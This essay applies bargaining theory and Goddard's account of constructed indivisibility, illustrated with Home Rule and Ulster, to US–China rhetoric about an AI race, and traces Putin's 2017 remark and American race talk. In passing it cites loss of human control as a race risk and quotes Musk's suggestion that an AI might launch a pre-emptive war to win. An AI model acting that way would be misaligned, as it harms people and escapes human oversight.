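# Winner-take-all rhetoric and whether AI supremacy can be bargained over

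## What does it mean for a stake to be indivisible?

Winner-take-all rhetoric about artificial intelligence (AI) is the claim that the leader in the technology will gain lasting dominance and that everyone else will lose what matters most. Political leaders, company executives and essayists have made this claim since 2017, usually about the United States and China. If one country will get everything and the other nothing, the two have nothing to negotiate, and each has reason to develop AI as fast as it can.

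Political scientists call a stake indivisible when no way of sharing it, dividing it or compensating for its loss is acceptable to all sides. Thrones are the usual example, and scholars have also included holy places and ethnic homelands. Scholars disagree about where indivisibility comes from. Sometimes it seems to lie in the thing itself, since a country has one crown. But several scholars of territorial conflict argue that leaders often create it by claiming land in terms that leave no room for compromise. Constructed indivisibility comes from how people describe and claim a stake, whatever its physical or technical nature. If AI is a case of it, talk of a race with a single winner may help cause the contest it describes, and a different way of talking might make a deal possible again.

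### The bargaining range

The theory behind this comes from the study of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon (1995), is about why states fight wars even though wars destroy lives and wealth. Whatever terms two states reach at the end of a war, they could have agreed on the same terms at the start and avoided those losses. An explanation of a war therefore has to show what stopped the two sides from reaching such a deal, not just that one of them expected to gain by fighting.

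In Fearon's model everything in dispute lies on a line from 0 to 1. Call x the share that goes to state A, so that state B gets 1 − x. If the two fight, A wins with probability p and the winner takes the lot. The war costs A an amount cA and B an amount cB. Assume that both are risk-neutral, which means that they value a gamble at its average payoff. Fighting is then worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers a settlement to war if x is greater than p − cA. B prefers it if 1 − x is greater than 1 − p − cB, or in other words if x is less than p + cB. Both do better than war with any settlement that satisfies

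p − cA < x < p + cB

and this interval is the bargaining range. It is cA + cB wide. As long as war costs both sides something, there are peaceful divisions that both prefer to it.

In Fearon's illustration, two players can keep 100 dollars if they agree on how to split it. Either can instead start a fight, which costs each of them 20 dollars and gives each an even chance of taking the whole 100. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30 dollars to each player. Both do better with any split that gives each of them more than 30 dollars, from 31 and 69 to 69 and 31.

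The result depends on some assumptions, and wars can start when they fail. If each player is certain of winning, each values the fight at 80 dollars, and 100 dollars can't be split to give both that much. Talking may not help, because a state that wants good terms has good reason to exaggerate its strength, and its rival knows this. Wars can also start if a leader prefers an even chance at everything to a certain half, though Fearon thinks few leaders have been so willing to gamble, with Hitler as a possible exception. The remaining assumption is that the prize divides smoothly, so that some available split always falls inside the range.

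Fearon's model measures the costs of war relative to the value of the prize, which matters a good deal for talk about AI. If the prize rises from 100 dollars to 1,000 and the cost of fighting stays at 20, the fight is worth 480 to each side, and the acceptable splits run from 480 to 520. That range is 4 per cent of the prize, down from 40 per cent. A government that comes to believe the stakes are enormous can thus have very little room to bargain, even over something divisible.

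With AI, the alternative to a deal is more often an unrestrained race than a war, but the same arithmetic applies. p becomes A's chance of winning the race, and the costs of war become each side's costs of racing. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) name three dangers: losing the race to a rival, setting off a war, and losing human control over the AI itself. The first is already included in p. The other two belong among the costs, and because a loss of control would ruin both countries, it widens the range of deals acceptable to both sides from both ends. But it affects only the calculations of governments that believe the danger is real, and Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligent AI as science fiction.

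### A prize nobody can split

Now suppose the 100 dollars is a single banknote that no one will exchange for smaller ones. Only two peaceful outcomes remain, and in each, one player gets 100 dollars and the other gets nothing. The player who gets nothing would rather fight, since a fight is worth 30 dollars. Any split that gives each player between 30 and 70 dollars would still satisfy both, but they have no way to divide the banknote.

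A side payment, meaning money, goods or concessions on another issue, can make a settlement acceptable. For example, one player could take the note and pay 50 dollars to the other. If they can do this, the note is indivisible only in a literal sense. The players could also toss a coin for it.

| | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|
| Fight | 30 | 30 |
| Even split, if the money divides | 50 | 50 |
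| Coin toss, before the coin lands | 50 | 50 |
| Coin toss, after A has won it | 100 | 0 |

Before the coin lands, the toss is worth 50 to each player, while a fight is worth only 30. The loser of the toss gets nothing but can still expect 30 from a fight, so it will attack unless something binds it to the result. Both players can foresee this, so a toss that can't be enforced doesn't protect them from a fight.

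Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) argues that even when the disputed object is as indivisible as a crown, there is always a peaceful arrangement that both sides prefer to war. The argument covers any way of settling the dispute, however complicated, as long as both sides know the odds. A ends up with the object with probability pA and B with probability pB. Fighting destroys a fraction dA of the object's value if A prevails and dB if B does, so the process is worth pA(1 − dA) to A and pB(1 − dB) to B. A lottery with the same odds and no fighting is worth pA and pB, which is more for both. Powell compares this to a contract dispute, in which both parties would rather go to arbitration than pay for a trial, provided the arbitration is binding, because it has little to offer if the loser can sue anyway.

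The states lack a way to bind themselves. This is a commitment problem, in which both sides would gain from a deal but at least one would later have reason to break it. Powell concludes that indivisibility is not a separate cause of war. In his account, rational states fight because they hide what they know or because they cannot make binding promises.

The argument is sound, but indivisibility still matters because it makes a peaceful deal harder to enforce. An even split of 100 dollars needs no enforcement, because a player who holds 50 can expect only 30 from fighting for the whole sum. With the banknote, every peaceful outcome leaves someone with less than they could expect from a fight, so it has to be enforced. If each player first gave 35 dollars to a trusted third party, who would keep the money if that player attacked, the loser of the toss would expect 30 − 35 = −5 from fighting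 and would leave the winner alone. Sovereign states rarely have anyone to hold such a deposit. Fearon mentions that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts, so enforcement without courts is possible, at least among people who expect to deal with each other again.

Side payments have a similar weakness. A player who receives 50 dollars upfront and puts it out of the other's reach can still attack and expect 80 dollars in total. Paying in instalments that end at the first attack would fix this, but the payer may stop paying once the other side has grown too weak to object.

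That last difficulty is the commitment problem that Fearon regards as the source of preventive war. A declining state may fight a rising one, even if it doesn't expect an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, when the rival can demand more and can't be held to its earlier promises. Powell works out how large the shift in power must be. If the rival's chance of winning will rise by Δ, and war destroys a fraction d of the prize, then states that care enough about the future will fight once Δ(1 − d) exceeds d. If war would destroy a fifth of the prize, a rise of more than 25 percentage points is enough.

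Some stakes shift the balance of power when they change hands. In 1939 Stalin wanted a few tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, in part because they could not trust him to stop there, and the Winter War followed. Fearon remarks that the stake in such a dispute can look indivisible when the problem is that each concession strengthens the side that receives it. Powell reports that Fearon later showed even this need not lead to war if small concessions bring only small changes in power. The weaker state then concedes a little at a time. Bargaining breaks down when a concession shifts power abruptly, as giving up a mountain pass might, and in Powell's version of the model the shift must be large.

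### Kings, provinces and public opinion

Fearon also found indivisibility a weak explanation, but for a more historical reason. Disputes between states usually have many parts, and states can trade one part against another, pay each other, or take turns. European princes once routinely bought, sold and partitioned land. The United States bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and as late as 1898 President McKinley looked into buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

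But states often fail to do any of this. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian War in 1870 was over which prince would take the Spanish throne. In principle the two candidates could have alternated, and Fearon imagines the Habsburg ruling for three years and the Hohenzollern for one. He observes that this would have offended so many conventions that no government could have carried it through at home. Territory also became harder to divide, though more slowly. At the Congress of Vienna in 1815, statesmen could still trade provinces with some freedom. By the end of the First World War, the land was no harder to partition physically, but nationalism had made such trades much harder because leaders who gave up land had to answer to a public that thought of it as its own.

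Fearon says such stakes are often "effectively indivisible" because of domestic politics and "other mechanisms". He said little more about those mechanisms because his subject was how far one can explain war between rational states that each act as a single person. Constructivists, who study how shared ideas and public argument shape what states want, took up the question. Stacie Goddard, for example, traces indivisibility to how states justify their claims while they bargain.

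Powell knew this work but was not persuaded that it explained war. He accepted that states may bargain harder over some kinds of issue, and that the reasons are worth studying. But he argued that a lottery would still be better than fighting, however the parties came to see the stake. This seems to answer only part of the constructivist case, because a lottery is itself a settlement that people have to be willing to accept. If a public regards a province as sacred, a government that proposes to toss a coin for it may fall, just as a Spanish government could not have offered its people a rota of kings. A bargain can fail because the parties cannot commit to it or because they cannot accept it, and the two problems need different solutions. States with a commitment problem need inspectors, deposits or guarantees. If no compromise is acceptable, somebody first has to change what people think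 the dispute is about.

### What AI supremacy could consist of

Whether rivals could share "AI supremacy" depends on what the phrase refers to, and people who use it tend to switch between meanings. The systems in question are usually hypothetical. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans, and superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive work. Writers set different thresholds for both. Rendall and colleagues measure AGI against the most competent humans. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), measures it against the median human but sets a higher threshold for superintelligence, which should reliably outdo tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem.

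A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, even nuclear-armed ones. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, points out that dominating rivals may require much more than the power to destroy them. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) adds that the leader could keep its advantage indefinitely. Because the term describes power over other states, a country could have by far the best AI in the world without having a decisive strategic advantage.

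It helps to separate the benefits of AI from the capability itself and from control over it. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) draws related distinctions between four things that companies call "democratisation": wider use of AI, wider participation in building it, a wider spread of the profits, and a wider say in governing it. The paper also warns that these can conflict, as when a public votes to restrict access.

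The benefits of AI are the income and goods it yields, and they are about as easy to divide as anything states bargain over. Money, medicines and computing time can be shared in any amount. Under the Windfall Clause, a scheme described by Seger and colleagues, AI firms would bind themselves to give away a meaningful part of their profits in any year when those profits exceeded a set share of world output, such as 1 per cent. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that leading states could bring others into a treaty by distributing AI resources and technology, which would be a side payment. Some benefits may spread without any agreement. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold each year, so work that costs a billion dollars today would cost less than a thousand dollars in ten years. It is less certain that promises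 to share benefits would be kept, because courts can hold a firm to a Windfall Clause but no court could enforce a promise made by a state that had pulled far ahead of the others.

Capability means having powerful AI systems. It is easier to share than land in one respect, because a state that hands over a copy of an AI model keeps the original. Genewein and colleagues stress that people can copy such systems perfectly, including their memory. Sharing also comes in degrees. A developer can publish a model outright, let outsiders query it over the internet, or admit a few approved researchers, and Seger and colleagues treat these as points on a scale. Their examples show how hard it is to keep access limited. Meta restricted the weights of its LLaMA model, the numbers that make the model work, to approved researchers and others it vetted, but the weights leaked a week later. The chips that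 run the copies cannot be shared this way, because a chip can be in only one country's data centre at a time.

But capability is also a source of power, like the Finnish islands, and a rival may care less about having good AI than about who is ahead. Two states cannot both be ahead, but they can be level. Whether a leader could safely let its rival catch up depends on how power responds to small differences in capability. If power rises smoothly with capability, states can trade capability in small steps, as in Fearon's result on gradual concessions. If some threshold turns a slight lead into domination, the last step before it is like the mountain pass. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) doubt that any single level of capability would give its owner a decisive advantage over a rival one level below. They add that a wide lead may be impossible to keep if well-resourced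 states can steal model weights. Neither point is conclusive, and essayists who urge a national AGI project argue the reverse.

The all-or-nothing description is most plausible for control, meaning the final say over others. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace anarchy, in which no one stands above states, with hierarchy. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a think-tank analysis, says that if the United States alone had superintelligence, China might expect either the Communist Party to fall or the country to cease to be a great power. It is hard to see what side payment could make up for that, and the stronger state could take back whatever it had paid.

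Winning the AI race might also not give a country control over its rivals. Fearon makes this point in a chapter for Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), using North Korea as a comparison. The United States has a vastly larger economy and thousands more nuclear warheads, but this has given it no noticeable ability to make the Kim government stop its weapons programme, let alone to remove that government. On this view, AGI could make a country immensely rich without giving it command over any rival that can still strike back. An article from LawAI, a research group on law and AI, also concludes that the winner of the race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives.

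If control turns out to be attainable, states might still limit it or hold it jointly, but the obstacle is again commitment. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how a leading state could credibly promise to respect other states' sovereignty. Part of the answer would be AI systems that follow published rules even under pressure, and ways for countries to prove to one another that their systems do so. It lists both as unsolved research problems. Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI might itself help states make binding commitments, which would ease the problem if it came in time. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a form of joint control, an AI project led by the United States with allied governments and companies. Its proposed partners include Britain and Canada, which already share intelligence with the United States. It counts shared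 costs among the advantages and joint decision-making among the drawbacks.

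## How can the way a claim is argued make a stake indivisible?

The political scientist Stacie Goddard thinks that politicians argue their way into indivisible disputes, usually without meaning to. She proposed this theory in an article, *Uncommon Ground* (2006), and expanded it into a book on Northern Ireland and Jerusalem, *Indivisible Territory and the Politics of Legitimacy* (2009). She studies legitimation, the public reasons an actor gives for why its claim is rightful. A government that wants a province can say that the inhabitants voted to join, or that God promised the land to its people. Both reasons support the same demand, but it is much harder to see how the province could be divided if the claim rests on a divine promise than if it rests on a vote, which can be split by district.

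### From a useful argument to a deadlock

The process starts with ordinary political competition. Politicians look for language that will win support at home and pressure the other side to concede, and they try to outbid rivals who are doing the same. Goddard stressed that most don't want a long and violent conflict, in a summary that the political scientist Charli Carpenter quoted in Duck of Minerva's *Territoriality and Beyond* (2009).

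Any argument attracts some groups and offends others. Goddard uses network theory, the study of ties between people and groups, to work out the effects. An argument that appeals to people on both sides builds ties between their coalitions, and each side can come to see some justice in what the other wants. If it appeals to one side and insults the other, those ties weaken, and the leader making the argument comes to depend on the supporters who liked it best.

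That dependence produces lock-in, where a leader's earlier public arguments and the supporters they attracted hold the leader to a position. A leader who built a following by calling a city sacred can't offer half of it without losing that following to somebody who still calls it sacred. When two such leaders claim the same city, neither can admit that the other's claim has any merit, so no division is acceptable to both, even though the city itself hasn't changed.

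In *Constructing Indivisibility*, the theoretical chapter of her book, Goddard (2009) places herself between two older explanations of indivisibility. She says rational-choice theorists assume the problem away by reducing it to the mechanics of bargaining. Constructivists who trace indivisibility to ethnic or religious attachment make it look inevitable, although politicians can put the same identity to different uses. Carpenter gives the example of the Bosnian city of Tuzla, which avoided major ethnic clashes in the Yugoslav wars because its mayor encouraged residents to think of themselves as citizens of one city, and their attachment to an undivided place helped keep the peace.

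### Home Rule and Ulster

Goddard's Irish case concerns Home Rule, the demand for an Irish parliament that would govern domestic affairs while Ireland stayed in the British Empire. Home Rule was a way of dividing sovereignty, and its early advocates tried to make it acceptable to the British. Daniel O'Connell, who had led the campaign for Catholic emancipation, called in the 1830s for repealing the Act of Union, under which Westminster governed Ireland. Goddard (2009), in her *Introduction* to the Irish chapters, notes that he insisted the Irish crown was "inseparably annexed" to the British one. His movement had failed by the mid-1840s.

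Isaac Butt, a Protestant Tory, gave the idea its later name and form. According to the historian Matthew Kelly, Butt wanted an association of like-minded gentlemen, not a mass party, and defined Home Rule in terms meant to appeal to Irish Protestants and British opinion. In Ulster, the northern province where most Irish Protestants lived, politics did not yet divide neatly by religion. *Rotten Protestants* describes how the Liberals there kept both Catholic and Protestant supporters through their commitment to land reform.

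Charles Stewart Parnell, who led the Home Rule movement in the 1880s, needed the support of people who wanted complete independence, so he avoided telling them that Home Rule would be the final settlement. In 1885 he told an audience in Cork that no man had the right to fix the boundary of the march of a nation. Moderates could take this as a remark about the distant future and republicans could take it as a promise, while Unionists, who wanted to keep the Union with Britain, took it as a threat. *Home Rule, 1870-1914* (2019) includes the line alongside the widespread suspicion that Home Rule was a step towards independence. The Liberal prime minister, William Gladstone, strengthened that suspicion in 1886, when his first Home Rule bill proposed to remove Irish members from the Westminster parliament.

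His opponents also chose their arguments deliberately. Lord Randolph Churchill, an English Conservative, wrote in a private letter in February 1886 that if Gladstone went for Home Rule, "the Orange card" would be the one to play, meaning an appeal to Ulster's militant Protestants. Days later he warned loyalists at the Ulster Hall in Belfast that Home Rule could come upon them like "a thief in the night", according to the Northern Ireland Assembly's *Covenant Lecture*. Hempton (2016) reports in *‘For God and Ulster’* that the Protestant churches also made a moral case, arguing that they lived among the Irish people and could see what nationalism did to character, property and Christian institutions. Kelly points out that unionists were technically defending a single parliament, but in their polemics they called Home Rule a threat to the whole connection with Britain.

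By 1886 the mixed Liberal following in Ulster had given way to a division between unionists and nationalists, largely along religious lines. Some Protestants supported Home Rule, but Loughlin (2016) has no doubt that they were few in *The Irish Protestant Home Rule Association and nationalist politics, 1886–93*.

When another Liberal government introduced a Home Rule bill in 1912, the two sides had been arguing over Home Rule for a quarter of a century. Nearly half a million men and women signed the Ulster Covenant against the bill, according to the Dublin Review of Books' *Unionisms and Partition*. Randolph Churchill's son Winston, by then a Liberal minister, planned to speak in favour of Home Rule in the same Ulster Hall, and a Presbyterian clergyman wrote to his son that unionists were threatening riot and murder if Churchill spoke there.

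Both sides also claimed democratic support. Reid, in *Democracy, Sovereignty and Unionist Political Thought during the Revolutionary Period in Ireland*, describes how nationalists appealed to the majority in Ireland, while unionists appealed to a majority in the United Kingdom and another in Ulster. Both accepted majority rule but disagreed about whose majority counted. Neither could recognise the other's majority without giving up its own case.

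Politicians did try to divide the island. In June 1912 a Liberal backbencher, Thomas Agar-Robartes, proposed leaving the four counties with Protestant majorities out of Home Rule. *The eve of war* reports that Unionists objected on principle, but that their leader, Sir Edward Carson, and his supporters voted for the proposal on tactical grounds. History Ireland's *The search for ‘statutory Ulster’* explains that Carson thought Home Rule for the rest of Ireland would be dead if Ulster's resistance succeeded. In November 1913 David Lloyd George won the cabinet's agreement to exclude the four counties for five or six years, after which they would come under Home Rule automatically. A conference at Buckingham Palace in July 1914 also failed.

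Nationalists thought the government was asking them to accept a temporary exclusion, but by 1916 ministers had promised unionists in writing that it would be permanent, and the attempt at a settlement collapsed. Drawing a border was already hard because Catholics and Protestants lived side by side in counties such as Tyrone and Fermanagh. Ministers also had no description of the border that both sets of leaders could repeat to their followers, as the theory in *How Northern Ireland Became Divisible (and Why Jerusalem Has Not)* (Goddard 2009) would predict. Goddard concludes that politicians' rhetoric had narrowed the range of legitimate positions until no negotiated settlement was possible. By her count, the conflicts that followed killed 3,624 people over most of a century.

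It is less clear how much of this the arguments caused. Loughlin (1986), in *Gladstone, Home Rule and the Ulster Question 1882-93*, traces the Ulster problem to the political crisis that Home Rule provoked. That counts against the idea of an ancient and unavoidable quarrel, but the demand for an Irish parliament may have been enough to provoke the crisis, however its supporters argued for it. Ronald McNeill, a unionist politician who wrote the account in Library Ireland's *Organisation and Leadership*, recalled that loyalists needed no propaganda among themselves because nobody needed converting. McNeill had an interest in making the movement look unanimous, but if he was even partly right, Churchill helped to organise an opposition that already existed. An argument resonates most with people who were already inclined to agree, so its effect is hard to separate from that of the inclination.

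Ulster also had a commitment problem of the kind Powell describes. Unionists feared that a Dublin parliament would demand more once it existed, and no Home Ruler could bind his successors to ask for nothing further. Parnell had said in public that nobody had the right to limit such demands. His speech helped him at home but worsened the commitment problem, because it made any later promise of moderation harder to believe.

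### Holy places, homelands and emergencies

Ron Hassner, who studies conflicts over holy places, traces indivisibility to what people believe about the place itself. A site resists division when people think splitting it would destroy most of its value, agree on where its boundaries are, and know of nothing that could replace it. The baby that King Solomon proposed to cut in half meets all three conditions.

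Hassner, in *The Path to Intractability*, argues that as a territorial dispute ages, people come to see the land as more of a single whole, with clearer boundaries and fewer substitutes. He thinks people's initial view of the territory and the physical limits on settling it can be used to forecast how stubborn a young dispute will become, but that nobody can predict when it will end. Goddard would look instead at what politicians have said about the land and whom their arguments attracted. On her view, an old dispute could soften quite suddenly if leaders found a different justification. The two positions are sometimes closer, since Hassner, in *War on Sacred Grounds*, also analyses compromises that reduced conflict at holy sites in Jerusalem in 1967 and in Mecca in 1979.

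People think of a cemetery or a house of worship as having definite edges, but the anthropologist Richard Sosis argues in *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* that they do not think of sacred lands this way. He thinks scholars who call such land indivisible have been too pessimistic. If he is right, a vague boundary makes compromise easier, because people can give up part of a territory without feeling that they have broken it.

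Monica Toft, who studies ethnic war, starts from where people live. A group that is a majority in its homeland tends to see control of that land as part of being a nation. A state with many minorities may refuse to let any region go, because others could follow. Toft illustrates this with Russia's two wars in Chechnya. In her account, unlike Goddard's, both causes exist before anyone argues the claim.

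Toft also considers time horizons. A nationalist or a believer may value an endless future, so that one generation's losses matter little compared with permanent possession. This shrinks the bargaining range, as any very large prize does in Fearon's model. A forecast of permanent AI dominance has the same effect on anyone who believes it and cares enough about the distant future, even though no homeland is at stake.

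In securitization theory, which Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and their colleagues developed in the 1990s, a speaker declares that something threatens the survival of a state or a people and asks for measures outside the normal rules. The declaration succeeds only if an audience accepts it. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) applies the theory to American efforts to present Europe's reliance on Chinese AI hardware as a security threat. European companies and officials who have had good experiences with the technology may not be persuaded.

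This theory suits AI better than Goddard's in one respect, because a government can call a rival's AI dangerous without claiming that AI belongs to anyone. But it mainly explains how leaders obtain extraordinary powers, and explains less about why two governments can't reach a deal. An emergency that both accept could even push them towards a deal, if they believe they face the same danger.

The geographer Stuart Elden admires Goddard's case studies but complains in *Thinking Territory Politically* that she never defines territory and asks only how people come to see it as indivisible. Saying that the people of Northern Ireland should decide its future, for instance, assumes a border that one side regards as part of the problem. "Jerusalem" could likewise mean the old city, its suburbs or a much wider area. Elden also objects that hardly any theorist holds the view Goddard attacks, that territory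 is indivisible by nature. This objection is weaker, because he makes an exception for hard-line politicians, and politicians do the bargaining. The point about borders is more serious, as the 1912 argument over whose majority counted shows, and it applies more strongly to AI, where nobody has drawn a border.

### A right to a province and a forecast about AI

The politicians Goddard describes claim a right to something that already exists, whereas winner-take-all rhetoric about AI mostly predicts what a future position will bring. "Ulster is British" and "the leader in AI will rule the world" can sound equally uncompromising, but the claim about AI could turn out to be false. Researchers can look for evidence on how long leads in AI last, how easily rivals copy the leader's systems, and whether nuclear weapons would still deter a state with much better AI. Evidence of this kind could not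 settle who was entitled to Ulster.

In Ireland, deadlock came from the parties' incompatible claims about who had the right to rule. The United States and China could instead reach deadlock by agreeing on a prediction that the leader in AI will dominate everyone else, because they would then have nothing to divide. Each would only have to fear the other's ambition, not think it illegitimate. They could therefore reach deadlock without the last stage of Goddard's process, in which each side becomes unable to recognise the other's claim.

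Irish history gives some reason to doubt that forecasts are easier to abandon than sacred claims, even though a politician can drop a forecast by saying that the evidence has changed but can't give up a sacred claim without betraying the people who believed in it. Bourke, in *Political and religious ideas during the Irish Revolution*, finds that the opposing camps made competing predictions about how church and state would work under Home Rule and under the Union. The signers of the Covenant made a partly economic forecast when they declared that Home Rule "would be disastrous to the material well-being of Ulster". Only setting up Home Rule could fully test that forecast, and people who expected ruin would not agree to try it.

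A forecast that nobody dares to test is nearly as hard to argue with as a claim of right. A government that believes the leader in AI will rule won't test that belief by letting its rival take the lead. It can still observe the effects of smaller leads, but people who expect everything to change at some threshold can always reply that nobody has crossed it yet.

Speakers also mix forecasts with claims of right. Someone might argue that the leader in AI will rule the world, so a democracy must lead. The conclusion depends on a view about who deserves to win, and Goddard's theory applies directly to that view. The view implies that a Chinese lead would be wrong as well as dangerous. Better evidence about AI might reduce the sense of danger but would do little to make a Chinese lead seem rightful.

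### Would AI leadership pass Hassner's test?

The answer depends on whether supremacy means the benefits of AI, the capability or control over others.

| | Does it lose most of its value if split? | Do rivals agree on what it is? | Can something else replace it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A holy shrine | Yes | Yes | No |
| Benefits of AI | No | Roughly | Mostly |
| AI capability | Only if being ahead is what counts | No | In part, for example with nuclear weapons |
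| Control over rivals | Yes | In outline | Not for a state that loses its independence |

Control most resembles a shrine, but governments are now building capability, and its boundaries are vague. A country might lead in the quality of its best models and trail in the number of its chips or in how widely its businesses use AI. No authority has established which of these measures decides the race. By Hassner's conditions, this ought to make AI leadership easier to share than a temple, and Sosis's argument about land supports the same conclusion. Each government could choose the measure on which it does best and tell its public that it was ahead.

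But vagueness can also make agreement harder. Politicians could use "Ulster" to mean four, six or nine counties, which gave them more proposals to make but also something else to disagree about. A government that can't tell who is ahead in AI can't easily tell when it would be safe to slow down, and a treaty has to define whatever it limits.

The boundaries of the stake may also sharpen, as Hassner expects in an ageing dispute. If leaders on both sides begin to speak of AGI as a finish line, they turn AI leadership from a loose set of comparisons into a single event with one winner. Engineers might still disagree about what counts as AGI, but if both governments acted as if they knew, AI leadership would become more like an indivisible shrine, even with no change in the technology.

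### What Goddard's theory would predict

If the theory applies to AI, we would expect leaders to use winner-take-all language when they need something at home, such as money for data centres or lighter rules for companies. The strength of that language would depend more on the audience than on the technical evidence. Groups that gain from a race would unite in support of the language. People with ties to both countries, such as scientists with colleagues on the other side or firms that sell there, would lose influence or start to defend those ties as a way of winning.

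Lock-in would be evident when a leader wanted a deal but couldn't defend it. Opponents would call equal limits a surrender, even if the limits made the country safer, and quote the leader's own speeches as proof. The leader might then present the agreement as a victory, or avoid putting it in writing.

On Powell's account, by contrast, positions should harden when the balance of power is about to shift or when neither side can check what the other is doing, whatever anyone has said in public. Better inspection should make an agreement possible, even after years of talk about a race. On Goddard's account, two governments with excellent inspectors could still fail to agree if neither could justify the deal to its own supporters. It would count against Goddard's account if a leader who had promised dominance then signed strict limits and suffered no political damage.

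Winner-take-all rhetoric can help cause a deadlock only if it comes before positions harden. Leaders who adopt it only after a rival's progress has frightened them may just be describing a fear that they and their voters already had.

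## Who has said that the leader in AI will rule the world, and what did they claim?

Vladimir Putin made the best-known statement of this kind on 1 September 2017, when he said of AI that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world." He was in Yaroslavl, giving an "open lesson" on Russia's future for the first day of the school year, and more than a million schoolchildren were due to watch online. He also told them that AI was the future of all mankind and that it brought huge opportunities as well as threats that were hard to foresee.

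In a less famous part of the remark, Putin called it "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how with other nations (Associated Press, 2017). He compared this to the way Russia shares its nuclear technology, according to Meyer (2017) in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*. He also predicted that drones would fight future wars and that a side that lost its drones would have to surrender, according to Wang in *Putin*, a report for the Chinese broadcaster CGTN.

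The Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017) is a transcript of Putin's opening remarks, in which he told pupils that competition between countries was always strong and explained that he meant competitors, not enemies. The transcript doesn't include the passage on AI, so the English wording of that passage comes from news reports, whose translations differ slightly but agree on the substance. In GantNews's version, Putin wanted to keep any one "pair of hands" from getting a monopoly.

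Putin's full remark is less all-or-nothing than its reputation suggests. He thought that a sole leader in AI would gain enormous power, that nobody should be the sole leader, and that a leader could share the technology. But he compared this to sharing nuclear technology, and Russia exports reactors and fuel while keeping its warheads. If it treated AI the same way, it would share the benefits and some of the capability, but not the part that gives one state power over another.

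The promise was also easy to make, because a country that is behind loses nothing by offering to share a lead it doesn't have, and it has an obvious interest in stopping anyone else from getting a monopoly. Quartz's *Vladimir Putin sees global monopolies and drone wars within artificial intelligence* took Putin's remark about monopolies as a sign that Russia would cooperate with other countries, but noted that Russia had little presence in mainstream AI research.

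### How the remark travelled

WIRED's *AI Fuels New Global Arms Race* (2017) opens with Putin giving students "tips on planetary domination". It quotes his line that the leader in AI will rule the world but omits the one about monopoly. Horowitz's *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) also begins with only that half of the quotation. Meyer complained that some "more excitable outlets" had presented the remark as a Russian plan to take over the world.

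The Verge, a technology site, made a smaller change to Putin's wording. According to UNIAN's *Competition between nations for AI superiority most likely cause of WW3*, the Verge article quoted him on the *nation* that leads in AI. The news agencies had translated his words as "whoever" or "the one", which could also mean a company.

In response to the Verge article, Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, tweeted on 4 September that competition between countries for AI superiority was the "most likely cause of WW3 imo" (Fortune, 2017). He added that an AI might start the war itself if it judged a pre-emptive strike the most likely way to win, according to The Moscow Times' *Musk responds to Putin AI predictions on global dominance*.

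Putin's claim was about the size of the prize for leading in AI, while Musk's was about the losses from competing for it. In Fearon's model, a bigger prize narrows the range of deals both sides would accept and larger losses widen it, so someone who believed both men would have to work out which effect was stronger.

Some commentators read Putin more mildly. The business author Bernard Marr suggested on LSE's business blog that Putin might have been pointing to AI's benefits for business and society, and that the new rulers would be business and social leaders with the power to change whole industries. But Marr conceded that Putin was most likely talking about both kinds of leader. Nocetti (2020), writing for the French institute Ifri, called the remark hyperbole and described Russia as an outsider in AI. He still thought that belief in AI's almost unlimited potential was driving fierce competition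 between the United States and China.

Putin's later statements are more defensive. In November 2023 he warned that the West must not have a monopoly on AI, as Reuters' *Putin says West can't have AI monopoly* (2023) reported. In a speech covered by Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia’s AI ambitions*, he said that Russia could not become "critically dependent on foreign systems" and needed its own language models. He has also said that Russia's sovereignty and place in the world depend on its results in AI, according to TASS, the state news agency. These are high stakes, but every state can have this kind of sovereignty at the same time, because Russia can build its own language models without China or the United States losing theirs.

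### The race in American politics

American politicians were talking about AI leadership before Putin's lesson. In the autumn of 2016, Senator Ted Cruz told a hearing that ceding leadership to China, Russia and other governments could have "grave implications for national security", according to Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* (2026). Cruz was warning of harm, which is a weaker claim than saying that the leader in AI will rule the world.

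The National Security Commission on AI, which the former Google chief Eric Schmidt chaired, was similarly measured in its 2021 report. It warned that China's plans, resources and progress "should concern all Americans" and asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Three years later another official body, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, went much further. Rendall and colleagues quote its recommendation that the government set up a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to race to acquire AGI.

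Democrats used the same language. Senator Chuck Schumer warned that "if America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere", and listed the economy, the military, science and education. In his farewell address in January 2025, President Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in developing AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this line alongside his warning that AI needs safeguards.

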